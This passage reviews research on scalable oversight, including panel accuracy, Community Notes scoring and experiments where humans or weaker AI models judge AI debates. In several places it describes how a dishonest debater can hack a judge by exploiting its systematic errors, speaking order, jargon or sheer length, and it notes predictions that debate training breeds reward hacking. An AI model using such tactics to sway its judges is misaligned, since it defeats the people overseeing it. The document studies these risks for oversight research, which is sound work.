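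*SLMJury* shows that a panel can be barely more accurate than a single judge. Its best single judge was right 89.55% of the time about whether an answer was correct. If three judges of that accuracy erred independently, their majority would be right about 97% of the time. The researchers formed ten three-judge panels from their top five judges, and the best panel reached 89.61%, using three times the computation. The top judges shared most of their mistakes, even though they were different models, or at least different versions.

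### How Community Notes scores a note

People in the same political camp also make correlated errors. If 80 people on the same side of a dispute approve a note, their approval may provide only as much evidence as that of a few independent checkers. The Community Notes scoring rule is designed to separate approval due to a rater's side from approval the note would get regardless of side.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, describe the method as matrix factorization, which means explaining a large table of ratings with a few numbers for each rater and each note. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The model's basic form is

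predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here μ is the baseline, or average, rating. The rater's leniency, *i*ᵤ, is high for someone who marks almost everything helpful, so that person's approval adds little to a note's score. The note's quality is *i*ₙ, which Li and Bakker call its helpfulness score. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, *f*ᵤ, by the note's viewpoint, *f*ₙ, and is positive when the two have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs.

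The program finds the values that best fit all the ratings, without any information about what raters believe. The viewpoint numbers therefore reflect the main pattern of disagreement among raters, which on X closely follows politics. By convention, the platform counts raters below −0.15 as left-leaning and those above 0.15 as right-leaning.

Suppose the raters form two camps, with viewpoints of −1 and +1, all raters are equally lenient, and the baseline is 0.5. The table shows the values that fit four notes.

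| Note | Average rating, left | Average rating, right | Quality | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: only the right likes it | 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| B: both camps like it | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| C: neither camp likes it | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| D: 60% of each camp likes it | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0 |

For note A, the model predicts 0.5 + 0 + (1 × 0.5) = 1 for a rater on the right and 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0 for one on the left. Viewpoint explains the whole difference, so the model attributes none of the approval to quality. For note B, viewpoint explains none of the approval, so the model attributes it to quality.

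If the right now has 80 raters and the left has 20, note A has 80% approval and note D has 60%, so a simple vote would rank A first. The quality scores don't change, because they depend on each camp's average rather than its size, so D still scores higher. The real system is less exact because it has to estimate every rater's viewpoint from limited data.

A note with few ratings also gets a lower score. The program adds a penalty for every quality score that differs from zero, and the penalty is the same however many ratings the note has. If *m* ratings point to a quality of *r* and the penalty has weight λ, the best fit is

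*i*ₙ = *r* × *m* / (*m* + λ).

With λ = 5, an arbitrary value, note B would score 0.25 after five ratings and 0.40 after twenty. If the threshold for publication were 0.4, a note that every rater liked would still need twenty ratings to be published.

X shows a note publicly once its score exceeds a threshold. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system, write in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a note in practice needs at least 10 ratings. Notes rated neither helpful nor unhelpful overall keep the label "Needs More Ratings". In June 2026, 54% of the notes with that label had fewer than 10 ratings, so many of them may have kept it mainly because too few people rated them.

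### Approval across viewpoints is not truth

The quality score estimates how much raters would approve of a note after setting aside their viewpoint and leniency. The score can be good evidence about accuracy if the camps make different mistakes. Suppose half of all notes are true, and each camp acts as a single checker that approves 70% of true notes and 30% of false ones. If one camp decides alone, 70% of published notes are true. If both must approve and their errors are independent, 84% are true, but 51% of true notes stay hidden, compared with 30% when one camp decides. If both must approve but they share one answer half the time, as in the copying example, only 75% of published notes are true.

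Both camps may approve a wrong note if they share a misconception. Suppose one rater in twenty in each camp is a pharmacologist who marks a wrong note about Zelnorm as unhelpful, and all the others mark it as helpful. The average rating in both camps is 0.95, so the note's quality score is 0.45, which would pass the 0.4 threshold. Because the pharmacologists are split evenly between the camps, the viewpoint term does not capture their disagreement with the other raters.

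Conversely, a true note gets a low quality score when it embarrasses one side. If its average rating is 0.2 on the left and 1 on the right, its score is only 0.1, however good its sources are. The rule is therefore least likely to give high scores to notes on the most divisive disputes.

Writers can also aim directly at approval. Miller and colleagues explain that the largest AI writer on X drafts several notes for a post, then chooses among them using a model that predicts whether people will find a note helpful. This selects for better notes if raters can check the sources, but otherwise it encourages helpfulness hacking. The calculation also assumes that the past ratings it uses to estimate viewpoints are sincere, but coordinated accounts could rate notes strategically to appear to belong to the other camp.

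None of this shows that wrong notes are common. A study by Allen and colleagues, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But there are plenty of authoritative sources on vaccines, so raters can look up most claims.

### Systematic errors in a debate

Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026) that a dishonest debater can look for the judge's mistakes and exploit them. As Carro and colleagues summarise the paper, systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury might reduce the danger. Voudouris and colleagues also warn that a larger jury won't help if its members share a bias, and that safety depends on the worst claims a debater can steer towards, not on the judge's average accuracy.

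The ledger debate shows why the judge's average accuracy is the wrong measure. Alice needs to hide a £100 error among 1,024 payments. Suppose the judge would approve a false sum at 10 particular payments, perhaps because of how the figures are laid out, but gets the other 99% or so right. If Alice knows which 10 they are, she puts her error at one of them. Even if Bob plays perfectly, his halving narrows the debate to that payment, where the judge approves the false sum and Alice wins.

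A jury can help a great deal if its members have different weaknesses. Suppose Alice wants to hide an error in a ledger of 1,000 payments, and each juror independently has a 1% chance of being fooled at any given payment. With three jurors, there is a 26% chance that the ledger contains at least one payment where she could fool a majority. With five, that chance falls to about 1%. But if a single payment would fool every juror, she can put the error there and beat a jury of any size. Five copies of one judge would all be fooled at the same payments, about ten in this ledger, so they would be no harder to fool than one judge.

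This argument rests on the premises that judges' errors are systematic and that a debater can find them. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists both idiosyncratic prior beliefs and systematic biases among the sources of human error in AI training. A jury can average out the idiosyncratic beliefs because they differ from person to person, so the threat comes from the systematic biases.

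*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) provides direct evidence for shared bias. People recruited online judged AI debates about detective stories. The researchers had one side use one of four rhetorical devices, such as jargon or length, and these moved verdicts towards that side by 7 to 11 percentage points. These estimates are imprecise, and even the largest, for length, narrowly missed statistical significance on its own (p = .052). The effect of speaking order was clearer. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

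A majority vote can amplify a bias that jurors share. Suppose 25 jurors hear the same debate, each with those two accuracies and otherwise independent errors. The majority is right about 91% of the time when the truth comes first, but only about 18% of the time when it comes second. Voting therefore widens the gap from 22 points to 73, and a liar who could arrange to speak first would win about four debates in five.

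Showing half the jurors the debate in reverse order would take this advantage away from the liar, because the bias would pull the two halves in opposite directions. But the average juror is right just 52% of the time, so 25 jurors would reach only about 58% accuracy, and it would take about 1,000 independent jurors to reach 90%. Even these figures are optimistic, because a confusing story would mislead many jurors at once.

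Debaters may well find such weaknesses during training without being told where to look. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) predicts that debate training with current models will lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict what the debaters can do.

The evidence that diverse juries help is still thin. Carro and colleagues found that discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different AI models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of copies of one model showed a small, inconclusive drop. The diverse panels also had varied demographic personas, so the gain may not come from the mix of models, and the study did not test voting with diverse panels. The debaters argued for assigned statements and could not search for claims that would fool a particular jury, so the experiment measures average performance, not the worst case that Voudouris and colleagues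 worry about.

Choosing jurors for their differences is also hard, because two models with different names may fail on the same questions. *SLMJury* points out that building a panel whose errors overlap as little as possible requires knowing which questions each juror gets wrong, which nobody knows when the panel is in use.

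## Experiments with human judges of AI debates

The proofs assume a judge who checks small steps correctly, and the jury theorem takes each juror's accuracy as given. Since 2022, researchers have measured that accuracy by showing debates to people and counting how many pick the right answer. Some found no benefit from debate, and others found large gains. Much of the difference seems to depend on what the judges lacked at the start and whether a debater could say anything that would settle the question.

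### Early results and hidden texts

The first experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard questions about long texts. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues showed short debates to people who had not read the full text. Single-turn debates did not help them answer the questions (*Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*), and neither did two-turn debates.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters who could read a text that the judge could not see, and found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues also hid the text from the judge, but used language models as the debaters. People who judged those debates reached up to 88% accuracy on questions they would otherwise have struggled with, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial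 Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were optimised for persuasiveness, so in that setting greater persuasiveness helped the honest side more than the dishonest one.

Hiding the text from the judge favours debate for two reasons. Suppose the judge must decide whether a ship's captain turned back because of low fuel or a mutiny, and the text includes a sentence about the fuel gauge being near empty. First, a judge who has not seen the text can only guess, so accuracy starts near 50% and almost any honest quotation raises it. Second, in consultancy, an adviser defending the mutiny answer can quote an angry sailor and leave out the gauge, whereas in a debate the opponent will quote the sentence about the gauge.

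However, the judge could have learned as much by reading the page. An AI system that knows more than its supervisor may also reason better, and then the honest side may have no decisive sentence to quote, as with obfuscated arguments. Carro and colleagues cite Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who similarly argue that future systems will probably surpass people in logic and creativity as well as factual knowledge, so hiding a text imitates only part of the gap. Kenton's group found that when no information was hidden, debate did not consistently beat asking an AI judge for the answer directly.

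### COVID-19 claims and prior beliefs

Judges have no opinion about the ending of a story they haven't read, but people have strong opinions about many real disputes. Rahman and colleagues therefore used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against scientific papers. One claim compared how well homemade cloth masks and surgical masks block aerosols. Someone who correctly believes that masks help may still misjudge such a specific claim.

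The researchers chose 68 judges from 650 candidates, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence rating. In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either one. In the consultancy condition, one copy argued for an answer chosen at random. The researchers gave the models relevant sources to cite in both conditions and analysed 448 sessions of each.

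| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Overall accuracy rose 6.9 points with debate and fell 1.3 points with consultancy, where judges heard from only one adviser. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges, while consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. Rahman and colleagues write that debate helped mainstream judges most, by 15.2 points, but that figure is the gap in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. Among sceptical judges, debate's 4.7-point lead over consultancy was not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

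The study also recorded which side the adviser took, so we can put its results into the formula for consultancy. Judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser was right and fell from 61% to 37% when the adviser was wrong, so they moved about as far towards a false answer as towards a true one. At those rates, an adviser who was right more than about 70% of the time would have left judges more accurate than the debates did.

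For training, the comparison looks much better for debate. A model trained on these verdicts would have been rewarded for 63% of its false answers in consultancy, whereas the false side won only 30% of the debates.

Debate also gave judges a better sense of how much they knew. The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better, and someone who always said "50% sure" would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate. After consultancy, in which they heard a single adviser, they scored 0.335, which is worse than if they had always said 50%.

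Rahman and colleagues repeated the test with AI judges. They gave GPT-4o personas based on the participants' characteristics, including their age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. These judges were right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona, and after 77.3% when they did not. Without a persona, GPT-4o was right after 69.8%, almost the same as the human judges.

The personas did not make the model judge more like the participants. The model agreed with human verdicts on debates 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges with the same accuracies as the persona model and the participants would agree on about 61% of claims even if their errors were unrelated. The higher accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a persona can substitute for a human judge, and the study does not show what caused the increase.

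One weakness of the human experiment is that each person judged several debates on the same subject and could carry facts from one to the next. It is also uncertain whether debate narrows the gap between belief groups (p = 0.13 in the statistical models that accounted for repeated judgments by the same person).

### One debate for each judge

Carro and colleagues avoided this problem in October 2026 by showing each person a single debate. Their five human experiments had 507 participants. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. For each topic, the researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about it.

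For example, a participant first said whether supersonic aircraft exist. The next question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded exploratory research and then lost interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for these two answers in three turns of up to 100 words each, and the participant answered again.

The debaters also had to stick to the matching general belief, so the model on the false side had to argue as though reliable supersonic flight had never been achieved. This rule probably made some false answers easier to reject, because the model might otherwise have chosen a subtler lie.

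In this experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and 19 of the 23 people who changed their answer moved to the correct one. But the final score is still close to chance. 53 of the 92 people answered correctly, and if all 92 had guessed by flipping a coin, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time.

The other experiments supply more data, because two further groups read a debate and answered alone before they discussed it with anyone.

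| Experiment | People | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then talk with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then talk with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |

Across the three debate groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain is smaller than the headline 16 points, but it comes from 324 people, and their final accuracy is clearly above chance. The combined debate groups finished about 10 points ahead of the consultancy group, but that group had only 80 people, so a gap of that size could easily be luck.

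Judges' prior beliefs strongly affected their accuracy. In the debate-only group, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among judges with a true general belief. It rose more among those with a false one, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but most of them still chose the wrong answer after reading a correct argument for the right one.

Judges' confidence rose most after consultancy, which did not improve their accuracy. Their average confidence went from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale after consultancy, compared with 58 to 68 after debate. People who discussed the debate with others also became more confident but no more accurate.

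Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. To test this, they had 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answer a question about another claim on the same topic. 58.4% answered correctly, which does not differ significantly from chance (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). The confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so there may be a useful carry-over or none. They note that the two debate groups scored within a percentage point of each other, but the uncertainty on that difference is about 14 points either way, far too wide to show that the effects are equal.

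Voting produced the highest human scores. After the experiment, the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. These results are close to what the jury theorem predicts for three independent judges who are each right about 60% of the time. Groups in which most members began with a false general belief were right only 44.4% of the time, even with weighted votes.

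### The same debates before AI judges

Carro and colleagues then gave the debates to AI models. The models could already answer most of the questions correctly on their own, so the researchers also tested them with assigned general beliefs, half of them true and half false.

| AI judge | No assigned belief: before | No assigned belief: after | Assigned beliefs: before | Assigned beliefs: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
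| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 52.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 51.5% | 52.5% |

The three statistically significant changes are all gains, by GPT-5.2 with no assigned belief and by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with assigned beliefs. The paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is therefore too sweeping. Small open models did worse. Gemma-3-4B, with no assigned belief, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, as one would expect if it guessed when given two equally fluent arguments.

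When Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a judge with an assigned belief, debate pushed it further towards that belief. If the belief was false, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. A single adviser pulled it towards whatever the adviser said, so its accuracy rose from 11% to 21% with a false belief and fell from 92% to 75% with a true one. Someone who hears both sides can pick the one they already favour, but a single adviser presents only one side.

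It is hard to say whether a model with an assigned belief resembles a mistaken person. The model was instructed to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to revise its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that stuck to the false answer may just have been following the first instruction.

The panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies described earlier did not clearly benefit from voting. When seven copies discussed a debate instead, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. The researchers say this may challenge the idea that lies are harder to defend than to refute. They also mention the simpler explanation that the models held on to the assigned false belief more firmly than to the true one.

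On these questions, people would have got the right answer more often by asking one of the five larger models than by judging a debate. The human judges fell far short of the accuracy the AI could already reach alone, though we can infer little from this about future systems whose answers nobody can check.

### Debates built to mislead

None of these experiments had debaters look for weaknesses in the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Brown University, comes closer to doing so. Its 369 judges each read one debate about a detective story they had not seen. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had the whole story and were told not to invent facts.

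The researchers wrote an ordinary debate for each of four stories. They then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals using one of four devices: information placed to anchor the judge's view, logical fallacies, professional-sounding jargon, or extra length. Half of the rewritten debates helped the true side and half helped the false one, which let them separate the device's effect on judges from the effect of the truth.

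Across the four devices, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). In an otherwise even debate, the side using a device would win about 59% of the time. No device had a significant effect on its own. The estimated effect was largest for length, but the researchers also gave the longer side an extra supporting reason, so part of that shift may be due to content.

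The selection of debates makes the overall figure of 8.6 points harder to interpret. Six AI models first judged every manipulated debate, and the researchers kept a debate only if the manipulation swayed at least one model and pushed none the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. The figure therefore reflects the effect of devices that had already worked on an AI judge, and a typical piece of jargon may have less effect. But training a debater to win would also select whatever works on its judge, with far more attempts, so the figure could be too low for such a debater.

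Only 30% of judges who read a manipulated debate could say afterwards which side was biased, and 11% could name the device. Judges who identified the biased side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the bias may have protected them. But the question came after the verdict, so judges who had already rejected an argument may have been quicker to call it biased.

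Judges who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their decision were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The researchers suggest directing judges to such evidence, although they did not test whether this helps.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The order was fixed for each story, with the truthful side first in two and second in the other two, so the gap might partly reflect two easy stories and two misleading ones. A first-speaker advantage is still plausible because it would explain both figures, since judges chose the first speaker about 60% of the time whether or not that side was telling the truth.

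### Persuasion without an opponent

A debater's skill is useful to the judge only if it helps the true side more than the false one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured persuasive skill on a much larger scale in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint that first appeared in June and now includes a September follow-up. In four experiments with 6,923 people, AI models and human persuaders held one-to-one text conversations with participants, mostly about UK policy. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

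The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points compared with a neutral conversation, and AI moved people 4.6 points further. After practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, the debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and professional fundraisers increased it by about 7 pence.

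The AI's lead seems to come from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and answered in under a second. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12.

Accurate claims had no visible persuasive advantage over inaccurate ones. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was linked as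 closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

These are correlations, since the researchers did not randomize the accuracy of the claims. Policy opinions also have no correct answer, so the experiment could not show whether people ended up closer to the truth. It also does not contradict the central claim of debate, because nobody was there to challenge false statements. It does suggest that judges check very little themselves, and that an opponent would have to do nearly all the checking.

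It also suggests that length limits matter. Carro and colleagues capped each turn at 100 words, so their judges never faced 37 claims at once. An opponent who has to answer that many claims may run out of space or lose the judge's attention, even if every reply is correct. Two copies of the same model could make equally many claims, but nobody has shown that this would help the side arguing for the true answer.

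### Why the results differ

Hidden information explains part of the pattern. Michael's and Khan's judges gained from debate when the debaters had a text that the judges could not see, and the gains were smaller in the studies that relied on general knowledge. But the judges in the detective-story experiment could not see the stories either, and they were right only about 52% of the time. Parrish's judges also gained nothing from short debates about texts they had not read in full.

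A hidden text seems to help when the honest side can produce evidence that the judge recognises as decisive. A quotation can settle many reading-comprehension questions. In the detective debates, both sides worked from the same facts and argued about what they implied. For the false suspect, the researchers had picked the innocent character whom readers blamed most often. Rahman and colleagues' experiment falls somewhere in between, since its debaters could cite research on claims that experts had already settled.

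A judge's prior knowledge and beliefs also matter. Someone who lacks a fact can accept it from either side, but someone with a false belief has to give that belief up. Carro and colleagues give this as one reason their AI judges gained less than Khan's. Their human results fit this explanation only loosely, because the people with false beliefs improved the most, although they also had the most room to improve.

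Comparisons between debate and consultancy also depend on whether judges can ask questions and how often the lone adviser defends the wrong answer. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people could question the adviser but could only read the debate, which may have put debate at a disadvantage. Rahman and colleagues' judges could ask questions in both formats. In both studies the adviser defended the wrong answer about half the time, and much of debate's lead among mainstream judges came from the harm the adviser did in those cases.

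No experiment has varied these features one at a time on the same questions, so how much each contributes is unknown. The studies also used different models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, and none of the three recent studies trained its debaters to win.

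## Experiments with AI judges of stronger models

Studying human judges is slow and expensive, whereas an AI model can judge thousands of debates in a day. Researchers therefore often have a weaker AI model judge stronger ones, on tasks whose answers the researchers already know. The weaker model stands in for a person supervising a system more capable than they are.

In some cases the weaker model may be the actual supervisor. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, developers could naturally use one generation of models to judge, and so train, the next. *Confirmation bias* (2025) makes the broader point that if a weaker system judges accurately, its feedback could improve a stronger one.

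An AI judge is a less reliable guide than a human judge to what people would do. A small model may know more facts than most people and still get simple arithmetic wrong, and the debates that helped people in Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments gave little help to most of the AI judges. The judge and the debaters also often belong to the same family of models, so they may share blind spots that a person would not have. If debate helps an AI judge, that shows a weaker system can use a stronger one's arguments, but people might gain more or less from them.

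### Judges who can see all the evidence

Zachary Kenton and colleagues made an early broad comparison in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Each question had two possible answers. For some questions, the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see. For others, such as those about mathematics, logic or images, the debaters and the judge had the same material.

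The judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the adviser had to defend a randomly assigned answer. Debate also made the judge more accurate than it was unaided when a passage was hidden from it, but not consistently when there was no hidden passage. Stronger debaters improved the judge's accuracy only modestly.

Random assignment can make consultancy look worse than it would be in practice, so Kenton's group also tried *open debate*, in which one debater chooses its answer and the other must oppose it. Judges still accepted wrong answers less often than in consultancy. But they hear an objection every time, even when the chosen answer is correct.

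### A critic that is free to agree

Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal removed that requirement in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic decides whether it is correct and explains why. Both then speak for two more rounds. A weaker judge, which can see the problem and the solution, accepts or rejects the solution. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

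The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems, where a solution is correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. They also used the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and must apply it to a new grid with every cell correct.

The proposers solved 60% to 74% of these problems, so a judge could get a respectable accuracy by accepting everything. The researchers instead used *macro-F1*, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers and averages the two scores. For each class,

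F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms).

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct and the judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 70%. For the class "correct" it has 70 hits, no misses and 30 false alarms, so F1 is 140/170, or 0.82. For the class "incorrect" it has no hits, so F1 is 0. Its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.41. A second judge accepts 56 of the correct answers and 15 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is almost the same, 71%, but its macro-F1 is 0.65. If the verdicts were used as training rewards, the second judge would reward half as many wrong answers as the first.

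The table shows the results for five pairings of debater and judge. One point is 0.01 of macro-F1.

| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone: debater / judge | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | 0.766 | 0.906 | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
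| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | 0.615 | 0.773 | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate clearly helped in three pairings and had no measurable effect in the other two, although the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 3 points there. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy, and rejected correct ones about as often. A good critic can give the judge something specific to check, such as an input that makes the program fail.

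When the team described the work in a forum post, a commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected to the choice of macro-F1 because it gives higher scores to judges who say yes and no about equally often. On questions where half the answers are correct, a judge who accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, but one who accepts 90% at random scores only 0.40. Debate could therefore seem to help just by making judges say yes less often.

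In reply, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) calculated in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that, for the stronger Qwen pairing, the change in how often the judge said yes would alone have raised macro-F1 by about 1 point, compared with the 14 they measured. Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that were right, also rose significantly in all three successful pairings, by 7.6 points for Qwen and about 11 for Gemini and Opus, though these gains were smaller than those in macro-F1.

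The same commenter said the design sounded more like a grader with extra help than like adversarial debate, and the team agreed that it is not adversarial. The experiment shows how a cooperative critic can help a judge, but it doesn't test whether a judge can cope with a deceptive critic.

### What separated the pairings

According to the researchers, for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just repeating them.

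In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was slightly worse at this than a judge that saw only the solution. In the weaker Qwen pairing, it was better by 0.7 points, which is no real difference. Models found it easier to check an answer than to produce one in all five pairings, including the two where debate failed, so this advantage isn't enough to make debate work.

To test the second condition, the team reviewed samples of correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had done its own working. In the three successful pairings, judges had done so in at least 88% of the reviewed verdicts from full consultancies and debates. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% under consultancy but only 31% in debates. The weaker Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. These judges seem to have treated the critic's opinion as a reason not to check for themselves.

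Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment cannot show whether either condition matters without the other. The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings. The judge and debaters in every pairing also came from the same model family, which might make a critic's arguments easier for the judge to follow or the critic's mistakes harder to notice.

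Even the successful judges may have relied heavily on the critic. Their macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's own. In the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, because problems that mislead a critic are probably harder for the judge too. But Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably just accepting the critic's verdicts. If so, they could have used those verdicts directly and got much the same labels. A separate judge is most useful when the critic might be dishonest, and these critics had no incentive to be.

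### How much of the gain depends on the comparison

The 14-point gain for the stronger Qwen pairing depended a good deal on the judge's instructions. The original prompt included instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example. With a simpler prompt, the judge's macro-F1 under consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774, and debate's lead shrank to 7.3 points. The original instructions, meant to make the judge careful, had apparently led it to reject too many correct solutions when there was no critic to confirm them. The researchers regard 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate.

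Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the stronger 122B model, while keeping the original prompt, also reduced debate's gain over consultancy, to 3.3 points (0.837 versus 0.805). The judge was now the same model as the critic, so the critic's arguments gave it less new information.

Using extra computation for a second proposer did not have the same effect as adding a critic. With two independent proposers, each defending its own solution, the 35B judge did not clearly improve and the smaller Qwen3-4B judge did 5.6 points worse.

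Rebuttals added nothing measurable either. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. This matters because an opening statement takes much less computation than a full exchange. The researchers note that rebuttals might still help in training, which they did not test.

The forum post added three pairings on mathematics problems and counts two of them as successes, bringing the total to five out of eight. The results look less favourable if the judge starts from the solution alone, without the proposer's defence.

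| Mathematics pairing | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The proposer's defence made all three judges worse by persuading them to accept more wrong solutions. For gpt-oss, debate only undid this damage, and the judge did just as well when it saw only the solution. Of the three pairings, only the stronger Qwen pairing did better with the critic than with the solution alone. By contrast, in the three successful pairings on code and logic, full debate beat showing the judge only the solution by 15 to 19 points.

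### As the gap in ability widens

Five pairings cannot show how oversight changes as the overseen model gets stronger. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If a judge has rating *J* and its opponent has rating *D*, the judge's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *J*)/400)),

so a player rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. The researchers gave each model a rating for general ability, taken from a website where people vote on which of two AI answers is better. They then had the models play four games of oversight, and fitted lines that relate general ability to skill in each role. One game was debate, with 20 questions from each of four datasets. The judge won by picking the correct side.

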